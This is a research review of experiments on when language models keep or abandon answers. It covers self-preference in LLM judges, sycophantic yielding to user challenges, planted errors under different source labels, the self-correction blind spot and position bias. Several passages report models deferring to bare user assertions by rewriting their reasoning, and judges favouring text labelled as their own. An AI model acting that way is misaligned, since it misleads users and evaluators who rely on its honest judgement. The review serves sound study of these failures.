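When Gemma could see its first answer, the two biases partly cancelled. Seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it, while opposing advice still lowered that confidence about twice as much as it should have, after allowing for the boost. On average, Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was 0.09 too high, compared with 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden.

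### Copying, context or ownership

When Gemma kept a visible answer, it must have reread the question rather than just copying the answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a task that the model always got right, picking the even number from a pair of two-digit numbers. In some trials they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one and presented that as its own. A model that only copied would keep the planted answers as often as its real ones. Averaged over the kinds of advice, Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers and 8.8% of its own correct answers.

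That rules out blind copying, but Gemma still kept about a quarter of the planted errors on a task it otherwise never got wrong. Checking whether a number is even is also much easier than checking a latitude, and a model with no good way to check may rely more on its earlier answer.

Another possibility is that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the model. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was in the text, as the first answer was. Gemma changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible. Most of the effect remained, since this gap of 16 points is only a little smaller than the original 19. The paper is inconsistent about whether the difference between the two gaps is significant.

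Gemma's bias toward keeping a visible first answer disappeared when the researchers told it that the answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for consistency with the model's own choices, not from anchoring on whatever answer is present. However, the answer's stated source wasn't the only difference, because the researchers also described the other model's accuracy as unknown and invited Gemma to change that model's answer. Still, the result is consistent with experiments in which models failed to correct errors presented as their own words.

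The other models showed the same two tendencies, with one exception. The last two columns give the change in confidence with the first answer hidden, as a multiple of the change that Bayes' rule prescribes.

| Model | Fall in switching when answer shown | Switched under opposing advice, hidden | Switched under opposing advice, shown | Effect of opposing advice | Effect of agreeing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
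| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured | not measured |

Without advice, GPT-4o changed its answer only 0.7% of the time when the answer was visible, compared with 35.2% when it was hidden. But when an adviser disagreed, keeping the answer visible hardly reduced how often GPT-4o changed it. A small DeepSeek model failed to use the advice at all, and changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when it disagreed.

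A model can favour a choice more strongly when the prompt says the choice was its own. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, had one model choose between two candidates and another comment on neutral traits of both. They assigned the traits at random, so neither candidate deserved more favourable comments. GPT-4o scored the comments from −5 (hostile) to 5 (favourable). When the prompt described a candidate as "chosen", comments on that candidate averaged 2.30 and comments on the rejected one −1.6. When the prompt said "chosen by you", the averages were 3.50 and −2.3. In a similar test, 284 university-educated people commented on their own choices, and the averages were 2.11 and −2.17. Most of the 19 models tested favoured the chosen candidate, and larger models in a family tended to be less biased.

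### Self-preference and self-recognition

The ownership result is relevant to an older question, whether models rate their own writing highly because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They showed each model two summaries of a news article, one by that model and one by another model or a person, and asked which was better or which it had written. All three tended to favour their own summaries. GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after training on 500 articles.

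When training made a model better or worse at recognizing its own summaries, its preference for them rose or fell linearly. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, and found the same linear relationship. They then swapped the labels that named each summary's source. On one of two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary wrongly labeled as their own. The swap had no clear effect on the other dataset.

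These results suggest, but don't prove, that recognition causes the preference. Order also strongly influenced the verdicts. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. The researchers averaged over both orders, but Llama 2's verdicts reflected little besides position bias. In the experiments described earlier, Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition in models from the same year.

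Measuring self-preference is difficult because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of their quality. Even with this comparison, a judge that got a question wrong is probably bad at judging answers to it, so it may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for that in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. On questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, they replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge voted for the substitute just as often, its errors had nothing to do with authorship. When they repeated four earlier experiments, including Panickssery's, about half of the results lost statistical significance. On a test of general helpfulness, for example,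 Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers 39.1% of its vote on average, but only 6.8 points more than it gave the substitutes.

Some self-preference remained, and in one family, Qwen2.5, it grew with model size. On the same test, the excess was 4.9 points for the 7B version, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B, while the three smallest versions had none. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that self-preference on coding problems persisted when the texts were equally familiar to the judge, and that it was stronger when the judge identified the text as its own.

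The most useful recent evidence separates authorship from writing style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model repeatedly picked 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated all the models' selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no new text, so style could not reveal who had made a selection. But their selections differed enough that a simple classifier could identify the model half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

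Without labels, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average than the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 gave its own 4.88 and the others' 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

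They then added a label to pairs of selections that a judge had rated about equally. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as coming from "another language model" averaged about 4.5, regardless of their actual source. All ten judges shifted in this direction. The ratings were subjective, so a similar label might have less effect on a question with a checkable answer. But the finding extends the ownership effect to much newer models. It also suggests that when a model judges between two of its own answers, calling only one of them "your answer" in the prompt may give that one an advantage.

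Repeated review could make the problem worse. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, repeatedly criticise and improve their own translations, constrained texts and mathematical reasoning. The texts became more fluent and easier to understand, but the models also overrated their own output more. This tendency was weaker in larger models and when models received accurate outside feedback. Roytburg and colleagues' control suggests that the overrating may not reflect self-preference, because a poor judge of translation could overrate another model's revisions in the same way. Using a noisy judge to select versions also inflates their scores without any self-preference, because the judge tends to keep those it has overrated.

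### The first step in long reasoning

A model can also settle on an answer early within a single reply. Reasoning models often write out several attempts at a problem before giving a final answer. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 60 competition problems to a 7B DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B, and collected 64 solutions per problem from each. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and made the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the DeepSeek model's final answer was 40% less likely to be right, and Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern.

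That correlation could arise because hard problems produce both bad first steps and bad final answers. The gap remained when the researchers grouped problems by difficulty, although difficulty still varied within each group. For a more direct test, they took a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and gave it to the model as its first step. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The DeepSeek model's accuracy was 94.8% without this change and 28.5% with it. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 71.4% without it and 37.0% with it.

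These falls overstate the damage from a bad start, because they are measured against a model that has just received a correct solution. Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark, LaBoR, that compares a flawed first step with no first step. On its 53 problems, most of the eight models scored only 3.7% to 11.4% lower with the flawed step, even though the researchers had removed flawed steps from which two DeepSeek models could recover. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. A wrong start therefore lowers the scores of many reasoning models somewhat, but the better ones can recover.

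A model may also repeat an error without seeing its first answer. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer and, separately, for an answer after full reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model gave the same answer after reasoning 26% of the time on broad knowledge questions and 62% of the time on questions about short mystery stories. A larger Qwen model had similar rates. Some of these matches are coincidence, since multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers. The rest show that a model can seem to hold on to an answer when it is only making the same mistake twice, which is why the hidden condition in the DeepMind experiment is important.

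Shen and Yao also found a strong preference for the later answer. They stopped Qwen3-8B partway through its reasoning and recorded the answer it favoured at that point. When its final answer was different, they asked the model to choose between the two, without labelling the source of either answer, and balanced the order in which the answers appeared. The model chose the final answer 95% of the time on the knowledge questions and 98% on the mysteries. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer in 6.7% of cases on the knowledge questions and never on the mysteries.

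On the mysteries, the published rates imply that the final answer was right in only about 47% of the cases where exactly one answer was right, so the preference for the final answer did no better than chance. Shen and Yao attribute this preference to a bias toward longer reasoning. The model may instead have solved the problem again and reached the same conclusion as before, in which case it was repeating an error rather than favoring the longer or later answer. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by pairing the longer reasoning with the earlier answer.

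### What separates holding on from giving way

Confidence matters most when a model receives advice that contradicts its answer. A Bayesian reasoner with two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched much more readily. When its first answer was hidden and the adviser was right 50% of the time, it usually switched unless its confidence was above 77%. It therefore treated this advice as if it were right 77% of the time. For advisers who were right 60% and 70% of the time, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. Switching dropped abruptly above each threshold.

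The confidence that makes a model stand by its answer isn't always a good guide to whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Four models that answered without lengthy reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, each took two sets of questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68 at separating right from wrong answers, and the probabilities they gave their answers scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, and this held for four reasoning models too.

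A model's stated confidence may reflect its readiness to commit to an answer and have little to do with its evidence. When Kumaran statistically removed the overlap between stated confidence and the answer probabilities, the remainder still predicted commitment but barely predicted correctness. In Gemma 4, changing an internal signal linked to stated confidence also shifted the later decision about whether to answer. Declining to answer differs from switching to another answer, but the finding is a reason not to treat "I'm certain" as evidence that a model was right to keep its first answer.

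Visibility and contradiction have opposite effects on whether a model keeps its first answer. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers on factual questions, using these two factors and Gemma's initial confidence. Including whether the first answer was visible greatly improved the predictions on those questions. The fitted model also predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics.

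The same three conditions help explain why reviews have such different results. An invitation to change a visible answer isn't enough to make a model change it. Gemma received one in every trial and never changed a visible answer without opposing advice. "Are you sure?" may be enough because some models seem to take it as a hint that they made an error. How much a visible answer reduces switching also depends on the model. Under opposing advice, it cut o1-preview's switching by more than half but GPT-4o's by only four points.

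## Does it matter whether the answers come in turn or side by side?

Models usually choose a rival answer more often when a user raises it after they have answered than when they compare both answers side by side. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured this difference in eight models. Llama-4-Maverick adopted the rival answer 65.1% of the time when a user's follow-up gave that answer and its reasoning, compared with 40.6% when it saw the same two answers side by side.

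Kim and Khashabi drew 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets covering everyday common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Each model reasoned step by step and picked an option. Kim and Khashabi paired that answer with a conflicting one from another model, so only one of the two was the judge's own. Whenever the judge's own answer was wrong, the other model's was right. They aimed for an even split between right and wrong answers from the judge, and got 328 to 594 pairs per model.

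In the conversational version, the model saw its own earlier turn and then a user message containing the full reasoning for the rival answer. In the side-by-side version, the model was given the question and both answers in a new conversation and asked which answer was correct. The answers were headed "First Response" and "Second Response", and nothing in the prompt indicated that one was the model's own. The table shows how often each model adopted the rival answer.

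| Model | In turn | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.6% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.4% | 28.0% |

Seven of the eight models gave way more often when the answers came in turn than when they came side by side, although the overall gap was not statistically significant for DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini gave way significantly more often when the answers came side by side.

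### Fewer changes or better ones?

Adopting the rival less often is not an improvement in itself, since about half of the rival answers were right. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, makes the same point about newer tests: a model that is willing to update does not necessarily update selectively. Kim and Khashabi therefore also report a *correction rate*:

correction rate = adoption when the first answer was wrong − adoption when it was right.

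The correction rate is the recovery rate minus the harm rate. Averaged over the models, it was 24.6 points when the answers were shown side by side and 21.1 points when they came in turn. Because half of the first answers in these pairs were right, accuracy rose by only half the correction rate, or about 12 points side by side and 11 points in turn, though Kim and Khashabi describe the full 24.6 points as a net gain in accuracy.

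The two formats differ much more in how often models changed their answers than in how well they chose. Llama-3.3-70B adopted 43.4% of the wrong rivals when the answers came side by side and 80.3% when they came in turn. For right rivals, the figures were 69.7% and 91.6%. In the additive model, the follow-up raised the log-odds of adopting a wrong rival by 1.7 and a right one by 1.6. The other two Llama models show the same pattern, with increases of 1.0 to 1.3. Because the increase was similar for right and wrong rivals, the follow-up hardly affected how well these models could tell them apart.

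### "The answer should be C"

Kim and Khashabi also varied how the user put the challenge. Three formal versions gave the rival's full reasoning, that reasoning with half of its sentences cut, or only the rival's answer. The three casual versions were "Are you sure? I think the answer is C," a short remark on the first point where the two arguments differed, phrased like a student's comment on someone else's homework, and "The answer should be C." The figures are averages over the eight models, and the harm and recovery rates in the first row are calculated from the published results.

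| Challenge | Adopted | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |
| Formal, full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| Formal, reasoning cut | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6 |
| Formal, answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
| "Are you sure? I think…" | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
| Casual remark | 48.6% | 38.1% | 58.8% | 20.8 |
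| "The answer should be…" | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

The bare assertion gave no reasons and won 84.5% of the time, while the formal answer-only version contained the same information and won 24.1%. With DeepSeek-V3 the gap was wider, at 83.4% against 8.1%. The two versions differed in more than tone. The formal one told the model to take its prior analysis into account and reply with just a letter, while the casual one came with no instructions. A model could also read "The answer should be C" as an order to answer C. Llama-3.3-70B behaved as if it did, adopting 97.5% of the wrong assertions and 97.8% of the right ones.

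Most of the other models still accepted right assertions more often than wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 97.2% of the right assertions and 69.5% of the wrong ones. The correction rate understates this selectivity when adoption is very high, because if half the challenges are right, a model that adopts 84.5% of all challenges can score at most 31 points.

The quality of the argument also mattered. An independent judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored both sides of 319 pairs from the full-reasoning version on a 25-point scale. On average, the rival's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher when the model accepted the rival answer, and the model's own reasoning scored 2.6 points higher when it kept its answer. Kim and Khashabi read the conversations and found that the models seldom apologised, unlike older models. Instead, they changed or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer.

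The even split between right and wrong first answers affects which format looks best. Suppose the first answer is right in 70% of disagreements, as it might be when a strong model faces a less reliable challenger, and the recovery rate *r* and harm rate *h* stay the same. The change in accuracy is then 0.3*r* − 0.7*h*. Side-by-side judgement loses 5 points, the full rebuttal loses 12 and the bare assertion loses 25. The formal answer-only challenge, which had the lowest correction rate in the table, loses only 2 because the model seldom changes its answer. The side-by-side format is therefore the best of the seven when the first answer is right half the time, but it can lower accuracy when the first answer is usually right.

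### What else changed between the two formats

Kim and Khashabi do not report randomising the order of the two answers in the side-by-side version. Their published prompt has a slot for each answer but doesn't specify which slot held the model's own. If the model's own answer always came first, a preference for the first answer would have made the model adopt the rival answer less often and widened the gap between the formats. The same preference would have narrowed the gap if the model's own answer always came second.

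*PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured position bias by showing twelve judges pairs of responses in both orders. The judges chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. With a fixed order, a bias of that size would shift adoption by about 5 points. That is less than half the average 12.5-point gap between the formats, though it exceeds DeepSeek-V3's entire gap. It is far too small to explain the Llama models' gaps of 24 to 30 points, unless their position bias was much stronger than average.

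Position might also explain the exception. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the response presented first on 21 of 29 questions. This bias would have raised GPT-4o-mini's adoption rate in the side-by-side condition if Kim and Khashabi's prompt put the rival answer first, but if the rival came second, the exception is even harder to explain. Running the pairs again in reverse order would show whether position was responsible.

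A more serious problem is that the side-by-side prompt required the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before giving its verdict, whereas the full-reasoning follow-up required only a letter. The model could therefore use more computation to compare the answers when they were side by side. Letting models reason first reduced the influence of cue words in the arithmetic experiments of the previous sections, and it could have reduced the influence of the rival answer here.

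The apparent source of each answer changed too. In the conversation, one answer was the model's own and the other came from a user, but the side-by-side answers had no named author. The gap could come from deference to users, the competing answer's later position, or both. Two experiments that Kim and Khashabi didn't run could separate these causes. One would keep the two-turn format but present the competing answer as the model's own second attempt, and the other would keep the side-by-side format but label one answer as the user's.

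### The same claim under another label

The relabelling experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to isolating the source. They planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and then repeated it as a user message, a calculator's output or a memory entry. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, each tested on 30 problems, at least one external label significantly raised the share of trials in which the model openly rejected the claim. With the most effective label, the increase ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. GPT-4o's rejection rate rose from 40% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 53% to 93%.

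To check whether repetition or recency caused the increase, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a second copy in the same late position but still marked it as the model's own thought. Open rejections rose from 16.7% to only 23.3%, compared with 70.0% when the copy was a memory entry. For this model, the label accounts for about 47 points of the 53-point increase. The label's meaning also mattered, because replacing "memory" with a nonsense word produced an open rejection rate of only 30%.

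General warnings did not have the same effect. When Chen and colleagues left the claim in the model's reasoning and added a warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors, the rejection rate fell to 3.3%. A warning about the intermediate arithmetic reduced it to zero. They suggest that models can recheck their work but have little practice identifying and rejecting a specific thought of their own.

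The labels had much less effect on the final answers, as the results for the two largest models on arithmetic show.

| Where the wrong claim appeared | Qwen2.5-72B, openly rejected | Qwen2.5-72B, right final answer | Llama-3.3-70B, openly rejected | Llama-3.3-70B, right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning only | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Also as a user message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
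| Also as a tool output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Also as a memory entry | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant, though with 30 problems the test could only have detected large effects. Llama hardly ever openly rejected the calculator's wrong output, yet its final score was best in that condition. With the memory label, it nearly always rejected the claim and had its worst final score. Relabelling would therefore do little for a system that passes on only the final answer, but someone reading the model's reasoning would see many more errors pointed out.

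In a separate test, Chen and colleagues planted bare wrong claims in problems that the models had solved correctly. The models adopted at most 3.3% of the claims under external labels, while Qwen2.5-72B adopted about 83% of those in its own reasoning. In Kim and Khashabi's study, models often gave in to a user's wrong answer, but the users challenged them on questions where models disagreed, not on problems they had already solved. Instructions also affected the results. Adding one sentence that told Qwen2.5-72B to treat the memory entry as true and not verify it raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%. An outside source can therefore make a model more or less likely to accept a claim, depending on how hard the claim is to check and what the prompt tells the model to do with it.

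### The self-correction blind spot

Final answers did depend on the source in an experiment where the model wasn't asked to check them. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In one of the simplest items, the question is 1 + 1 and the supplied answer is 3. The model in Tsui's example corrected the 3 to 2 when it came from the user, but ended its turn without comment when the 3 was in its own reply.

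Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A blind spot of 0% means that the location of the error made no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovered from an error in its own reply. The average was 64.5% over 14 open-weight models without reasoning training. On arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 97%, so it reached the right answer only about 3% as often when the error was in its own reply as when it was elsewhere. Tsui also found blind spots of 52.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for its Claude Sonnet 4.

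The comparison changes both the source of the error and whether a new turn follows it. A user's message calls for a new reply, but a model that has just written "The answer is 3" can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot vary the two independently. Adding "Wait" after the error, which keeps it in the model's own reply but prompts the model to continue, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. This helps reconcile the results with those of Chen and colleagues, who instructed all their models to audit their work and found that they often reached the right answer wherever the wrong claim appeared. Much of the blind spot seems to be a failure to start checking, which almost any prompt can overcome.

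Still, the role itself has some effect. In one Llama and one Qwen model, Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished errors in the model's reply from errors in the user's message. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for user errors made the models correct more of their own errors, even though the text stayed the same. "Wait" hardly affected this pattern, so it appears to work through a different mechanism.

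Training explains much of the blind spot. In the standard training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a correction. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained between 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Models already trained for reasoning had little or no blind spot. A 70B Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved 91.6% of the arithmetic problems when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. DeepSeek-R1 openly rejected the planted claim in all 57 trials that Chen and colleagues ran.

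Tsui's main results come from errors that the models had not made themselves. To test natural errors, Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and some of these successes may have been lucky second attempts. Attributing an error to someone else therefore helps much less when the model actually made the error, probably because the model often lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong.

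### Do models resist corrections to their own drafts?

If a model is defensive about its own work, it should reject good corrections to that work more often than good corrections to someone else's. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested this with drafts that had to follow simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. A checking program confirmed that each draft broke a rule and that a small edit fixed it without breaking another. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation, where the prompt described the text only as "a draft response".

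Over 85 drafts, the authors rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there is no sign of defensiveness, but a small effect in either direction is possible. When authors rejected a good edit, 38 of their 39 stated reasons were supposed flaws in the edit, such as a broken rhyme scheme in a limerick. The other was a preference for the original.

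The fresh models are an inconsistent baseline because some were much stricter than others. Author models from all four families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the edits, while the fresh models rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. Showing each draft to a fresh copy of the model that wrote it would have better isolated the effect of authorship. The experiment also used mid-range models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because stronger models make too few mistakes on this task. Since every edit was good, the experiment can't show whether author models are better at rejecting bad ones.

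This fits only loosely with the DeepMind experiment, in which Gemma was more likely to keep an answer when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own. Whether an answer is the model's own may matter less when the answer's merits are easy to see. Gemma had to choose between two latitudes that it could not look up, whereas the model here judged a specific edit to a visible text, often against a rule that it could check by reading.

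### Moving the review to a fresh session

If the earlier conversation biases a review, reviewing in a new conversation should help. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), and Song added five errors to each. Song then compared four kinds of review. The first was done in the original session, with the full production history visible. The second was another review in that session, with the first review also visible. The third and fourth used new sessions, one containing the original request and the finished piece, and the other only the piece.

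Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. The fresh session given only the piece scored 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, the fresh session that was also given the request scored 23.8%, and the second pass in the original session scored 21.7%. Of the first session's leads over the other three, only the one over the second pass was statistically significant. The second pass seems mainly to have added false reports, since 21.0% of the problems it reported were real, compared with 26.2% for a single review.

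An earlier version of the paper claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song withdrew the broader claim after finding that one run of the single review had unreliable records. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Without it, the fresh session's lead over a single review was no longer significant. The fresh session had also come first in only one of the three runs.

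Language also complicates the comparison. The pieces and the same-session reviews were in Korean, but the fresh-session reviews were in English. Claude may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh sessions, but the scoring compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, which would put the English reviews at a disadvantage. The results give some reason to run a second review in a new session, but they do not show that one fresh review finds more errors than one review in the original conversation.

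## When answers are listed together, does their place in the list decide?

An answer's place in the list often decides whether it is picked, even where accuracy hardly changes. Reitich reshuffled four fixed answers to each of 200 arithmetic problems. The share of problems on which the selector picked the original answer fell from 79% to 28%, while accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. Current models' choices also shift while their scores stay steady. The favoured place differs between models, and for some models between tasks.

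### Four answers in two orders

Llama 3.2 wrote all four answers and Qwen 2.5 picked one, so Qwen was judging another model's conflicting answers, not its own. In the standard order, Llama's original answer came first. In the other run, Reitich shuffled the four answers and left the texts, instruction and settings unchanged.

Qwen favored the original answer mostly because it was listed first. In the standard order, where the original answer came first, Qwen picked it 79.0% of the time. After the shuffle, Qwen still picked whichever answer came first 67.5% of the time, but it picked the original answer only 28.0% of the time, close to the 25% expected from random picking.

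In the standard order, Qwen seemed able to tell right answers from wrong ones. It kept the original answer in 92.6% of cases when that answer was right and in 40.4% when it was wrong. After the shuffle, the two figures were 28.4% and 26.9%. Identical answers explain part of Qwen's preference for the first place, because all four answers gave the same number in 91 of the 200 sets, making every pick equally good. But even if Qwen took the first place in all 91, it must also have taken it in at least 44 of the other 109 sets after the shuffle, or 40%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

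Accuracy barely moved because the shuffle helped on some problems and hurt on others.

| Candidate answers | Problems | Accuracy, standard order | Accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 91 | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| They differ, but none improves on the original | 81 | 71.6% | 59.3% |
| The original is wrong and another is right | 28 | 46.4% | 64.3% |
| All problems | 200 | 79.5% | 77.0% |

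Shuffling the list led to ten fewer correct answers in cases where no alternative improved on the original, so switching away from it could only do harm. It led to five more in cases where the original was wrong and another answer was right, where the standard order puts a wrong answer in the favoured position. The net loss of five is well within what chance could produce in a sample of 200.

The counts can be reconstructed from the published rates. Of the 148 original answers that were right, Qwen changed 2 to wrong answers in the standard order and 12 after the shuffle. Of the 52 that were wrong, it corrected 13 in the standard order and 18 after the shuffle. The harm rate rose from about 1% to 8% and the recovery rate from 25% to 35%, with the same judge and the same answers.

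Qwen's preference for the first answer in the list worked like a policy of keeping the original answer, because the software listed the original first. That policy does well when the original is usually right, as it was here in 74% of cases. The 79.5% therefore overstates the selector's judgement, since it came partly from the order of the list.

### Steady scores and changing choices in current models

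Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, ran a similar experiment on much newer models. They used 1,700 multiple-choice questions on graduate-level subjects and law, each with 4 to 32 options, and presented the options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders. The options came from the tests, so the models were not judging their own answers.

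Reversing the order changed 170 of GPT-6.1-sol's choices. Of these, 56 went from right to wrong, 62 from wrong to right and 52 from one wrong option to another, so its score rose by six questions. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed 459 choices for a net gain of 19 correct answers, and GLM-5.3-Flash changed 620, more than a third, for a net gain of 26. Across all eight orders, the accuracy of the six language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, varied by 1.1 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

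Some of these changes would have happened by chance, so Song and colleagues also asked every question eight times in the original order. The most informative results come from twelve decision models that compute a probability for each listed option instead of writing a reply. When the order stayed the same, each model chose the same option all eight times on between 91.9% and 100% of the questions. Yet between 23.2% and 64.2% of their initially correct answers became wrong in at least one of the eight orders. Chance can explain only a small part of that loss for these models.

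Those percentages count an answer as lost if the model drops it under any one of the reorderings, so they are higher than a test with one reordering would give. The language models also ran at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have made them more consistent. Even so, a developer can't conclude that order is harmless just because the score stays the same when the options are reordered.

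### The favoured place depends on the judge and the task

In the swap test on summaries described earlier, GPT-4o-mini's preference for the later summary was weaker than Claude Haiku 4.5's and stronger than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Of its 329 non-tied verdicts that did not follow the text, 273 went to the later summary both times and 27 to the earlier one. The estimates in *BayesJudge* correspond to order terms of about 4.7 for Claude, 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.2 for DeepSeek on the additive model's scale. At those values, Claude would pick the later of two evenly matched summaries 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and DeepSeek 55%, though the DeepSeek estimate is compatible with no bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, however, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response, so the direction of its preference is not fixed.

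*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had eight larger models compare pairs of replies that contained the same answer and the same advertisement, and differed almost only in where the advertisement appeared. The models judged each pair on six questions, such as which version read more naturally. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts failed the swap test. The table gives the results for overall preference, averaged over replies that did and did not label the advertisement as sponsored.

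| Judge | Verdicts that failed the swap test | Share of non-tied verdicts for the version shown first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 49% |
| Kimi-K3 | 19% | 48% |
| Grok-4.1 | 22% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 36% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 38% | 39% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 38% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42% | 36% |

Most of these judges leaned towards the version shown second, but Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards the first. GPT-5.4 had no detectable lean, yet nearly a fifth of its verdicts still failed the test. A judge can favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others, and averaging over all pairs hides both errors. The prompt forbade step-by-step analysis and limited each reason to under 15 words, which may have made every judge less consistent.

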